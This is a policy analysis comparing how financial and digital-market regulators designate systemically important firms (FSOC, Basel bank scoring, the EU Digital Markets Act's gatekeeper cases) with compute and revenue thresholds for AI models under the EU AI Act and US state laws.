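The distinction would matter to a US agency with the power to designate AI developers. Analysts can estimate a company's chance of failing from its debts, its share price and the history of similar companies. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so the agency would be unwise to promise to calculate their likelihood in its guidance. It could more safely promise to assess what a model can do and how much harm could follow. Even then, a list of high scores on virology tests would have the same weakness as the Council's list of exposures. The agency would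 have to explain how a model with those scores could lead to deaths, who would have to misuse it, and what else would have to go wrong.

### Guidance that changes with the administration

The Council has since rewritten its guidance twice. In March 2026 it proposed another rewrite, which would bring back most of the 2019 version (Federal Register, 2026).

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
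| Try regulating the risky activity before designating a company | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weigh costs against benefits | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assess how likely distress is | Disputed in court | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meaning of a threat to stability | "Significant damage" to the economy | "Severe damage" | Could "substantially impair" the system's support for economic activity | "Severe damage" |

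The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) connects the proposed tests of cost and likelihood to the *MetLife* ruling. The likelihood test is milder than it sounds, because the Council would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely. It would use measures such as how close a company is to defaulting on its debts, and would assume that the economy was already weak and the whole financial industry under stress.

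Another change would give a company a chance to avoid designation. After a preliminary review, the Council would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the threat, and would generally expect them to complete those steps within 180 days. The Council admits that looking first at activities and weighing costs may delay its response to a threat that designation would address better.

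The proposal was still not final on 30 July 2026, according to CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), a review by the inspectors general of the financial agencies. At its meeting on 29 September, the Council voted only on its budget and minutes (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, 2026).

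It is unclear how much the wording matters. CIGFO found that the Council selected no company for designation between December 2019 and July 2024, and that its designations committee never met, although the committee's charter called for quarterly meetings. The last eight months of that period came after the 2023 guidance made designation easier. The Council said the committee had no company to discuss. Other committees continued to monitor threats. Perhaps no non-bank was dangerous enough, but the record also fits a simpler explanation, which is that a designation takes years of staff work, invites a lawsuit and may not survive the next election.

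If an AI law relied on designation, a developer that expected a friendlier administration could wait for it, as Kress thinks Prudential did. The developer might have even more reason to wait, because a delay of two or three years could cover a model's whole commercial life.

### The asset threshold for banks

Dodd-Frank covered large banks automatically, without a vote. Any bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets faced stricter standards, including regular tests of whether it could survive a severe recession. Mid-sized banks complained that the law treated them like JPMorgan Chase, which was about forty times as large. Greg Becker, chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold.

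In 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. The stricter standards no longer applied automatically to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, but the Federal Reserve could apply any of them, by rule to a group of banks or by order to a single bank, if it found this appropriate to protect financial stability or the banks' safety. The new law thus combined a fixed threshold with a power to cover banks below it, much as the EU AI Act combines a threshold of 10^25 operations with the Commission's power to designate models below it.

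The Federal Reserve used this power sparingly in 2019. Most banks in the range had to take its stress test only every two years, and the main rule on liquid assets applied only to those that relied heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets. That rule requires a bank to hold enough cash, government bonds and similar assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, mainly because technology startups deposited money they had raised from investors. It put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Two days later, the government guaranteed all the bank's deposits, including those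 above the normal insurance limit, because it feared the panic would spread. The government therefore treated the failure of a bank below the $250 billion threshold as a threat to the whole system. Signature Bank and First Republic, the other two large US banks that failed that spring, also had between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets.

The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, estimated that under the rules in force before 2019, Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. The rules also lagged behind the bank's growth. Its status depended on its average assets over four quarters, followed by a transition period, so it would not have faced its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024.

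The old rules would have required the bank to hold more liquid assets or face action from its supervisors months before the panic, without anyone having to single it out. A $50 billion threshold might still not have saved the bank, because no liquidity rule would have let it pay out $42 billion a day for long. The threshold was also not the only problem. When the bank failed, supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the number at similar banks, and had not forced it to fix them.

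The Federal Reserve could have imposed the same requirement by order. To do so, officials would have had to notice the danger, build a case against one fast-growing bank and explain why the lighter rules they had just written for banks of its size were inadequate. A discretionary power is much less useful than an automatic rule if officials have to act quickly and against their own recent policy. The European Commission has an advantage because it has not adopted a general policy of leniency toward models just below 10^25 operations, but it still has to notice a problem before it can designate a model.

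Size also indicates risk differently outside banking. The Congressional Research Service counted ten insurers and three other non-banks with more than $250 billion in assets in 2018, so a fixed threshold at that level would have covered thirteen companies instead of the Council's four. Many of the thirteen may have been less dangerous than a bank of the same size, because a bank's depositors can demand their money at any time, whereas insurers sell far fewer products that customers can cash in on demand.

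### Scoring the world's largest banks

The Basel Committee uses a formula with 13 indicators in five categories, each worth 20% of a bank's score:

| Category | Indicators and their weights |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Links to other financial firms | Lending to them, borrowing from them, and securities the bank has issued (6.67% each) |
| Services that are hard to replace | Assets held for clients and payments processed (6.67% each); underwriting and trading volume (3.33% each) |
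| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) |
| International activity | Claims on foreign borrowers and debts to foreign lenders (10% each) |

For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks, then multiplies by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the sample's foreign claims gets 300 points on that indicator. Since the indicator has a weight of 10%, it adds 30 points to the final score. A bank with at least 130 points is a global systemically important bank. Its score places it in a "bucket", which determines how much extra capital it must have. From 130 to 229 points, the requirement is 1% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. From 230 to 329 points it is 1.5%, and higher buckets require more.

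National supervisors can propose adding a bank that scores below 130 points or moving a bank to a different bucket. The Committee intends this for exceptional cases and expects documented evidence that the indicators have missed something important. Judgement therefore overrides the formula only occasionally, whereas the designation of US non-banks depends entirely on judgement.

A score of this kind takes account of more than size and still lets a bank predict its treatment fairly well. But the score is relative, so if every other bank doubles its foreign lending, a bank that changes nothing loses points, even though it is as dangerous as before. Providers of AI models face a similar problem with the EU AI Act's relative test of high-impact capabilities. Banks at least publish their figures every year, so a bank can calculate where it stands.

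### Shrinking at year-end

Most of the indicators have traditionally used a bank's position on the last day of its financial year. This gives a bank near the edge of a bucket a reason to shrink in December and grow again in January, a practice called window-dressing.

Suppose that Calder, a fictional bank, has a score of 235. It holds 4% of the sample's privately traded derivatives, which contribute about 27 points. In December it closes a quarter of these contracts, and in January it replaces them. Closing them lowers its score by about 6.5 points, to 228.5, which moves it into the lower bucket and reduces its capital requirement by 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets. If those assets are €400 billion, it needs €2 billion less capital.

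It is hard to prove that banks cut their activity in December to lower their scores, because markets are quieter then anyway. An expert quoted in Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* said the extent of the practice was long unclear, partly because of when most banks' financial years end. Researchers can compare banks that have a lot to gain from a lower score with those that have little to gain. If derivatives fell by 10% at the first group and 5% at the second, the ordinary lull would explain about half of the first group's decline, and the scoring rules would be a likely cause of the rest.

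A 2019 European Central Bank working paper found that systemically important banks cut several activities at year-end, and that banks with more to gain made larger cuts. The Basel Committee's research attributes around half of the year-end contraction it observed to window-dressing by global systemically important banks, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*. The adjustments were particularly large in derivatives, which banks can close and reopen relatively easily.

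In March 2024, the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the whole year for most indicators. It considered averaging quarterly, monthly or daily figures and preferred daily ones. With daily averaging, if Calder closed its contracts for only two weeks, its average would fall by about a twenty-sixth of the December cut, far too little to change its bucket. The Committee also considered requiring averages from every bank in the exercise. Scores are relative, so when one bank shrinks, the others' shares rise, and averaging only some banks' figures would distort the comparison.

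The trade associations GFMA, IIF and ISDA disputed the need for this, replying that they did not believe the proposal rested on "robust evidence" of window-dressing. They had an interest in doubting the evidence, because their members would have to pay for the extra data and might lose the capital savings. But they point to a real difficulty, since an estimate of "half" depends on how similar the comparison banks would otherwise have been.

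### Where AI developers differ from banks

Regulators found this behaviour in banks, whose figures are closely checked. Outside accountants audit a large bank's annual accounts, the bank files detailed reports with its regulators every quarter, and examiners can inspect its records. There is no comparable system of checks for training compute. AI developers count it from their own logs, without a common accounting standard. A regulator may therefore find it harder to detect a false compute figure than a temporary fall in a bank's derivatives.

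In one respect, though, compute is harder to manipulate than a balance sheet. A developer that has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations cannot lower that total at year-end, so it has to plan any avoidance before or during training. California's revenue test is also harder to manipulate at year-end than the Basel indicators were, because it counts sales over the whole year. A developer with $505 million in sales could still get below $500 million by delaying a $10 million contract until January, but a developer with $5 billion could not realistically delay enough sales to do so.

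AI developers also have fewer ways to get a designation removed. GE Capital could reduce the risk it posed to the financial system by selling its loans, but the developer of a dangerous open-weight model would not reduce the model's risk by shrinking its business.

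## Digital markets: designating gatekeepers

The AI Act's rebuttal clause borrows much of its wording from Article 3 of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022). The DMA regulates "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms stand between businesses and large numbers of customers. For example, an app developer that wants to reach iPhone owners has to deal with Apple. Gatekeepers have extra duties, such as getting users' consent before combining personal data from different services, and letting sellers offer lower prices elsewhere. The European Commission presumes that a company above certain thresholds is a gatekeeper, but the company can argue that it is an exception. Companies have argued this many times since 2023, and the EU's courts have begun to rule on it.

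### Three conditions and their thresholds

Legislators wanted the DMA to work faster than competition law, under which an authority has to investigate complicated facts case by case, usually after the damage. They therefore attached numbers to each of the three conditions that make a company a gatekeeper:

| Condition | When the Commission presumes it |
|---|---|
| The company has a significant impact on the EU market | It had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, *or* an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it offers the same service in at least three member states |
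| It provides a "core platform service" that is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users | The service had at least 45 million monthly end users *and* 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| Its position is entrenched and durable, or foreseeably soon will be | The service met both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years |

A core platform service is one of ten listed types, including search engines, social networks, operating systems, browsers, virtual assistants and cloud computing.

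Companies that do not yet earn much can still be covered, because either turnover or market value can satisfy the test. High turnover shows that a company already makes money from its users, and a high market value suggests that it soon could. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, met the test on market value alone. An AI law with a similar alternative would put a laboratory with rich investors but few customers in the same tier as its larger rivals, which California's revenue test does not do.

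### From notification to designation

A company that meets all the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate it. If the company doesn't notify, the Commission can designate it using the information available.

A company that wants to contest the presumption must send its arguments with the notification. It must show that "exceptionally", because of the circumstances in which the service operates, it does not meet the three conditions even though it meets the thresholds. If the arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption, the Commission can reject them and designate the company. If they do, the Commission can open a market investigation, which it should try to finish within five months. In practice, it has also accepted some arguments immediately when it thought they settled the matter.

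Suppose a company crosses the last threshold on 31 December and notifies the Commission at the end of February. If the Commission rejects its arguments against designation, it designates the company by about early May, and the duties begin six months later, in November. If the Commission instead opens an investigation in May and rejects the arguments in October, the duties begin the following April. An investigation therefore gives the company another five months without duties even if it loses, which is a good reason not to open one for every company that raises a doubt. Under the AI Act, a provider's duties continue during the dispute, so it gains nothing by prolonging it.

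A gatekeeper can ask the Commission to reconsider its designation at any time if the facts have changed substantially or the decision was based on wrong information. The Commission must review every gatekeeper's status at least once every three years, check every year for new gatekeepers, and keep a public list of gatekeepers and their covered services.

### Designation below the thresholds

Under Article 3(8), the Commission can designate a company that meets the three conditions but not all the thresholds. It must first investigate, with a target of 12 months, and it considers factors such as network effects (a service becoming more useful as more people join), access to data, and how hard it is for users to switch. If a company's position is not yet entrenched but soon will be, the Commission can impose only some of the duties. The AI Act has no similar set of lighter duties for models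 the Commission designates.

Apple's iPad operating system, iPadOS, was the first service the Commission designated this way. It had eleven times the required number of business users, but slightly fewer than the required 45 million end users. The Commission expected the number of end users to grow. It also found that iPad owners were unlikely to switch to another system, and that developers could not easily ignore such a large and lucrative group of customers, especially for games. The investigation took less than eight months, from September 2023 to April 2024.

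In November 2025, the Commission opened investigations into whether to designate two cloud services, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. Cloud providers fit the thresholds poorly because most of their customers are businesses. Someone who shops on a website that runs on Azure depends on Azure without signing up for it, so a threshold of 45 million end users may miss a service on which much of the economy relies. The same problem would arise for an AI model that people mostly use through other companies' products. The Commission aimed to finish the investigations within 12 months, by November 2026, and it is unclear whether it did.

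### Who has escaped designation

The table lists the main disputed cases, with the time from notification to decision, or from the start of the investigation for iPadOS.

| Service | How the Commission decided | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's browser | Accepted the arguments immediately | Not designated | 2 months, to September 2023 |
| TikTok | Rejected the arguments without an investigation | Designated | 2 months, to September 2023 |
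| iMessage, Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | Accepted the arguments after an investigation | Not designated | 7 months, to February 2024 |
| iPadOS | Investigated a service below the thresholds | Designated | Nearly 8 months, to April 2024 |
| TikTok's and X's advertising services | Accepted the arguments immediately | Not designated | 2½ months, to May 2024 |
| X (the social network) | Accepted the arguments after an investigation | Not designated | 7½ months, to October 2024 |
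| Apple Maps, Apple Ads | Accepted the arguments immediately | Not designated | Just over 2 months, to February 2026 |

The Commission has made a dozen exceptions under a clause meant for exceptional cases. This does not mean the standard is low, because companies rarely contest the status of an obvious gatekeeper such as Google Search, and most of the services that avoided designation had a much larger rival. Bing had many users but far fewer than Google. iMessage had enough users to meet the threshold, but Europeans mostly message each other on WhatsApp, and few businesses used iMessage to reach customers. The Commission found that X was not an important gateway for businesses either.

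An absolute threshold starts the designation process, but the outcome often depends on how the company compares with the market leader. A developer relies on the same kind of comparison when it argues under the AI Act that its model is far less capable than the leading ones.

The decision on Edge, Microsoft's browser, was the most controversial. Edge met the user threshold, but the Commission accepted that it was not an important gateway. Opera, which makes a competing browser, challenged the decision in the EU's General Court, arguing that Edge has a privileged position because Windows users have to go through it to download another browser (Stanciuc, 2026, *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*). The court ruled against Opera on 2 September 2026, more than two and a half years after the Commission's decision. The Browser Choice Alliance, a campaign group,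 stressed in *EU court ruling preserves status quo* that Edge had met every numerical threshold and called the case for designating it "stronger than ever".

Opera's argument had some merit, because Opera is itself a business trying to reach Windows users, but it would make almost any pre-installed browser a gateway, however few people kept using it. The case also shows that EU law may let competitors challenge a decision *not* to designate, which critics of the US financial council's release of Prudential could not readily do.

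### *ByteDance v Commission*

The fullest judgment on rebuttal so far is the General Court of the European Union's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024). ByteDance launched TikTok in its current form in the EU in August 2018, and by 2022 it had 125 million users there, nearly three times the threshold. ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and argued that TikTok was not a gateway. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, and ByteDance replied a week later. On 5 September, the Commission designated ByteDance a gatekeeper without a market investigation.

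ByteDance sued in November 2023. The court agreed to an accelerated procedure but refused to suspend the designation. It dismissed the case on 17 July 2024.

#### How much proof a company needs

ByteDance argued that raising doubts about the presumption, or offering initial evidence that it might be wrong, should be enough to force the Commission to investigate. The court disagreed because of the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in Article 3(5). It held that a company's arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question.

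The company does not have to disprove the presumption conclusively at this stage. The Commission had written at one point that ByteDance needed "convincing" evidence. The court said that it would have been wrong to demand conclusive evidence, but it concluded from the decision as a whole that the Commission had not meant to do so.

A recital in the DMA gives the company "the burden of adducing evidence", a phrase the Commission repeats in its AI guidelines. The court treated it as placing the full burden of proof on the company, so a provider would be more likely to lose an evenly balanced case under the AI Act.

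ByteDance did better on the kind of evidence it could use, because the court held that a company may use arguments not expressed in figures, as long as they relate directly to the presumptions. Otherwise, some presumptions would be impossible to rebut. For example, a company presumed to be entrenched because it met the user thresholds for three years could hardly rebut this using only the number of years. The DMA does exclude both economic arguments about market definition and claims that the company's conduct makes the market more efficient.

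#### The arguments the court refused

ByteDance pointed out that its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion. The Commission had called this irrelevant because ByteDance met the alternative threshold for market value. The court held that this was a legal error, since low turnover could help show that a company has little presence in the EU. But low turnover could not rebut the presumption by itself, because a company would then in effect have to exceed both thresholds to qualify. ByteDance's other arguments about its impact failed, so the designation stood despite the error.

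ByteDance also argued that most of its market value came from China. The court replied that the threshold uses global value because a company can spend money it makes in China on growing in Europe. ByteDance said its Asian businesses faced cultural and regulatory barriers in the EU, but it had not shown that these barriers stopped it from using its wealth there. TikTok's rapid growth suggested that they did not.

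ByteDance argued that TikTok was not an important gateway because the company lacked an "ecosystem", a group of connected services like Meta's that makes it harder for users to leave. The court accepted that an ecosystem can be relevant but held that a single service can be a gateway without one. The Commission had pointed out that ByteDance offered other popular services, including the video editor CapCut.

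ByteDance also argued that many TikTok users used other platforms, and that TikTok was smaller than Facebook and Instagram. But TikTok had already reached half their size in the EU, and the court noted that young people in particular spent a lot of time on it. Microsoft's defence of Bing worked because Google was so far ahead, while the gap between TikTok and its larger rivals was too small for the same defence to succeed.

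#### Why being a challenger did not help

ByteDance argued that TikTok was a challenger to the entrenched companies the DMA was written for. Meta and Google had both copied its short-video format, with Reels and Shorts, which suggested that rivals could still challenge its position. Engadget's *TikTok will still be a 'gatekeeper' under the Digital Markets Act* reports that the court agreed TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but found that it had since strengthened its position despite these competing products.

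A company can go from challenger to gatekeeper within a few years without overtaking the market leader. A service can have more than one gatekeeper, so TikTok could qualify despite Meta's strength. The DMA let the Commission start from a presumption, so it did not have to predict what harm TikTok would do. By contrast, the US council lost its case against MetLife partly because it had not estimated the harm.

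ByteDance's lawyers argued on appeal that the presumptions now catch fast-growing companies that are still fighting for market share, according to Courthouse News. The Commission replied that rapid growth was the reason to act, before a platform became impossible to challenge. Complying with the DMA does use up money that a challenger could spend on competing with Meta. But an exemption for challengers would be hard to end, because nearly every company has a larger rival in some market, and the Commission would have to keep deciding when a company no longer counted as a challenger.

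### The appeal and the standard of proof

ByteDance's appeal is the first gatekeeper case to reach the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and its Grand Chamber heard the case on 12 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026). On 15 October, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court, recommended dismissing the appeal. His opinion is not binding and covers only the parts of the case that the court asked him to address. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

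Schrepel (2026) explains in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that Biondi would keep the "high degree of plausibility" standard. In Biondi's words, a company's arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". If they are, he thinks the Commission must open an investigation before rejecting them, although the DMA provides only that it "may" do so. Companies that meet the standard would therefore have a right to an investigation.

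He also concluded that a company must submit all its evidence with its notification. A platform with years of user data can manage this. It would be much harder for AI developers if the courts read the AI Act the same way, because a developer may have to notify the Commission before its model is finished and can be tested.

Schrepel, a critic of the DMA, contrasts this with EU competition law, where the Commission must prove that a company abused a dominant position and the company can present new evidence in court. He searched 1,061 competition judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" in only one, the ByteDance judgment. He takes this as a sign of how far the DMA departs from competition law, which he attributes to the DMA's design rather than to a mistake by Biondi.

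The search is weaker evidence than it seems, because the General Court was interpreting the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in a new law, and older judgments on different laws could not have settled what they meant. The contrast in the burden of proof is more important. Under the DMA, a company may have to disprove its gatekeeper status even if it has done nothing wrong. But that status only brings duties, whereas a company that loses an abuse case has broken the law and may face a large fine.

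### Splitting and shrinking a service

A company near the thresholds might divide one service into several, each with too few users to count. Article 13 of the DMA forbids splitting services "through contractual, commercial, technical or any other means" to get around the thresholds. The Commission can still designate a company that does this, and can demand any information it needs to investigate a suspected split. Dividing the company into subsidiaries would not help either, because the DMA counts a whole corporate group as one company.

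Fennick, an imaginary app store, has 60 million monthly users in the EU. It moves its games into a separate store, leaving 40 million users in one and 35 million in the other, with 15 million people using both. Neither store reaches the 45 million threshold. If Fennick split the store to avoid the threshold, the Commission could treat the two stores as one, with 60 million users. If Fennick had launched the games store years earlier for commercial reasons, Article 13 would not apply, because it covers only splits made to avoid the thresholds.

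The Commission might avoid having to prove Fennick's motive by arguing that the two stores were always a single service, as it did with Apple's App Store. Apple said that the versions for its different devices were separate services. Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the General Court held on 8 July 2026 that they were one, because they all connect app developers with users. This argument is easier for a regulator to make than one under Article 13, which requires evidence of what the company was trying to do.

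But the Commission does not always combine related services. It treated iPadOS as separate from the iPhone's operating system, so it needed an investigation to designate iPadOS. AI regulators similarly have to choose whether to combine the versions of a model that a company trains, and that choice can determine whether any of them crosses a compute threshold.

Article 13 also does not stop a company from changing who uses its service. The Commission designated Facebook Marketplace, Meta's site for second-hand goods, in September 2023. Meta then took steps to keep business sellers off the site and asked the Commission in March 2024 to reconsider. The Commission withdrew the designation in April 2025 because Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users the year before. This was a real change in the service, but it is also a fairly easy way to escape designation for a platform that has 45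 million end users and depends little on businesses.

Meta had meanwhile gone to court to challenge the designations of Marketplace and the messaging service Messenger. On 3 June 2026 the General Court annulled Marketplace's designation but upheld Messenger's. Harneys' *EU Court partially annuls Meta's “gatekeeper” designations under the Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes Meta's win on Marketplace as the first successful challenge to a gatekeeper designation.

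According to PwC's *Digital Markets Act*, the court found two faults in the Marketplace decision. The Commission had relied on data from the previous three years and ignored changes made to the service at the end of July 2023, five weeks before the designation. It had also not adequately explained how it classified Marketplace. The Commission therefore still had to consider recent facts and give reasons when it relied on the presumption.

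Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson called the effect of Meta's victory "limited" because Marketplace had already been off the list for more than a year. The victory may matter more to other companies, because a company that changes its service just before a decision can now insist that the Commission take the change into account. The Commission may still conclude that the change makes no difference.

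### Two regimes without a rebuttable presumption

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers harms such as illegal content, uses a simpler test. A platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, has to assess and reduce the risks it poses to society. It can dispute the count, but it cannot avoid these duties by arguing that it is harmless. In *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the fashion retailer said that only people who saw other companies' products on its site should count. The General Court allowed the Commission to count all 83 million users, because Zalando could not show which of them had seen those products. Amazon lost a separate case that November, in which it argued that online shops do not pose the risks the DSA is meant to address. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission designated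 ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. The Commission added Roblox and Reddit as platforms in the same update. Hacker and colleagues think that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act. The DSA's user threshold suits harms that grow with the number of users, but it would miss a model with only a few hundred users that could help one of them build a weapon.

In the United Kingdom, a company's size makes it eligible for designation but creates no presumption that it should be designated. Under a law that took effect in January 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority can give a company "strategic market status" for a particular digital activity only if its global turnover is above £25 billion or its UK turnover is above £1 billion. The authority must also show, normally within nine months, that the company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position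 of strategic significance. It designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms on 22 October, each about nine months after opening its investigation. Google's search designation covers the AI-generated answers in its results but not its Gemini assistant, which the authority said it would keep under review. A designation lasts five years, and the authority decides separately which conduct rules to impose. The British approach avoids designating a company like Samsung merely for having many users, but it takes far more work for each company. The European Commission designated six gatekeepers on a single day in September 2023, about two months after they notified it.

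## Counting rules and safeguards against avoidance

A threshold of 10^25 operations or $500 million works only if developers and regulators agree on what counts toward it. Otherwise, a developer can stay below it by dividing a training run into smaller pieces, reporting less compute than it used, or moving costs or revenue to another firm. Clear counting rules make it harder to divide a run or move money, but they do little against a developer that reports a false total, which regulators have to catch in other ways.

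### What counts as training compute

In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) tells providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. California, New York and Illinois count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but their laws do not mention harder cases.

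*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes counting only computation that updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs tailored to that model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), by contrast, proposes counting nearly everything a developer spends on a project, because developers could use any exemption to hide compute.

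| | Commission guidelines | State laws | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and the developer's own fine-tuning | Count | Count | Count | Count, except training that only reduces risks to society |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, unless the data is public | Not mentioned | Does not count if other models could use the data | Counts |
| Discarded training runs | Do not count if people only learned from them | Not mentioned | Do not count | Count |
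| Training the larger "teacher" model in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned | Does not count | Counts, unless the teacher is another developer's open model |
| Models merged into one | All their training counts | Not mentioned | A shared base counts once, plus each model's extra training | Count, unless they are other developers' open models |
| Companies working together | The coordinator is usually the provider | Only affiliates' revenue is combined | Both companies' training counts | Formal partners count as one developer |

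Denholm, an invented company, uses 8 × 10^24 operations to pretrain a model, 5 × 10^23 to fine-tune it, and 2 × 10^24 to generate private training data with a teacher model. Training the teacher took 2 × 10^25 operations, and Denholm uses another 3 × 10^24 on a run that it abandons. Under the guidelines, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues would count 8.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, and Casper and colleagues would count 3.35 × 10^25, which is more than three times the threshold.

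**Synthetic data.** If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, the guidelines count the compute used to generate all 100. They exempt public synthetic data because a provider may be unable to tell it from the rest of the internet. Erben and colleagues would also exempt reusable private data, since a company that buys the same data from a supplier would not have to count the compute. But they acknowledge that recital 111 of the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts, so their rule is hard to reconcile with the Act.

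A developer could exploit the exemption for public data by publishing its own data or an early version of its model to keep the compute out of the total. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the developer openly released in, for example, the six months before development began. The guidelines have no such rule for data, but they do count the compute used to train any existing model that a provider builds on.

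**Discarded runs.** The guidelines do not count research that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". This makes sense for a failed run, but it is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a developer trains five versions of a model and releases the best, because the other four helped the developer choose. The guidelines count rejected data samples but do not address rejected models. Casper and colleagues would count all five versions, though they admit that it would remain unclear how to treat basic research shared by several projects.

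**Distillation** is probably the largest gap in the guidelines, because a small model can acquire much of a teacher model's ability without the teacher's training compute counting toward the small model's total. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of training R1, the more powerful model V3 learned from. New York briefly had a clause aimed at distilled models, but its threshold applied only to the cost of the smaller model's compute.

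A teacher model, whose outputs are used to train a smaller model, may itself be covered. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that companies cannot assume the AI Act does not apply to models they keep in-house. The guidelines treat a model as on the market if its provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. Using the teacher's outputs to train a commercial model might count as such a process. The heavier duties would then apply to the teacher, but the smaller model that the public uses could still fall below the threshold.

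These rules matter for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose pretraining compute was about 3% below the 10^25 threshold and which then learned from specialist models by distillation. The guidelines exclude the specialists' training, but they include the final model's own later training and probably the compute that generated the outputs it learned from. If this additional compute exceeded about 3% of the pretraining compute, V4-Pro is above the threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that one kind of fine-tuning took about 1% for Llama 3.1 405B, and that DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's compute after pretraining, so V4-Pro could be on either side.

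**Merged models.** If a developer trains ten models with 2 × 10^24 operations each and combines them into a mixture of experts, the Commission's guidelines count the total, 2 × 10^25. This prevents the developer from escaping the threshold by dividing the work. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 2 × 10^24, because they doubt that combining existing models adds capabilities in proportion to their compute. They concede that their approach could let developers hide compute. The Commission's rule may overstate what a merged model can do, but a provider can correct that by rebutting the presumption.

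Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a threshold does not discourage it. Erben and colleagues object that safety training often improves capabilities too. The guidelines exempt tests but count any training that updates the model. Since fine-tuning usually takes a small share of total compute, an exemption seems unlikely to protect much safety work, and it would give developers and regulators another rule to dispute.

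A company cannot avoid the AI Act by paying another firm to build its model, because the guidelines treat the company that commissions the model and puts it on the market as the provider. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, but the Commission decides case by case. The state laws combine the revenue of companies under common control but have no rule for independent partners, whom Casper and colleagues' definition of a developer would include.

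### When another company modifies a model

If a provider keeps training its own model, the guidelines add the new compute to the old total. A company that modifies another provider's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

The Commission chose a fraction because the same amount of extra data takes more compute to process in a larger model. Under the basic tier, the new provider's duties cover only its modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the new provider must notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties.

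If the modifying company does not know the original total and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. This fallback can be much stricter than the ordinary limit. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the ordinary limit would be 10^26, thirty times the fallback.

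The one-third rule also seems to leave a gap for models just below 10^25 operations. If another company trained V4-Pro with a further 10^24 operations, the total would be about 1.07 × 10^25. Because the modification uses much less than a third of the original compute, the company would normally not become a provider, and DeepSeek would not be responsible for compute that someone else added. The guidelines also do not specify whether successive modifications by different companies should be added together.

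The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently use at least a third of the original model's training compute, and describes the rule as forward-looking. Smaller modifications can still matter. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which extra training with about 2% of the original compute raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68%. Removing a model's safeguards can take even less compute. But the one-third figure is only an indication, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could argue that a dangerous modification makes its developer a new provider even if it used little compute.

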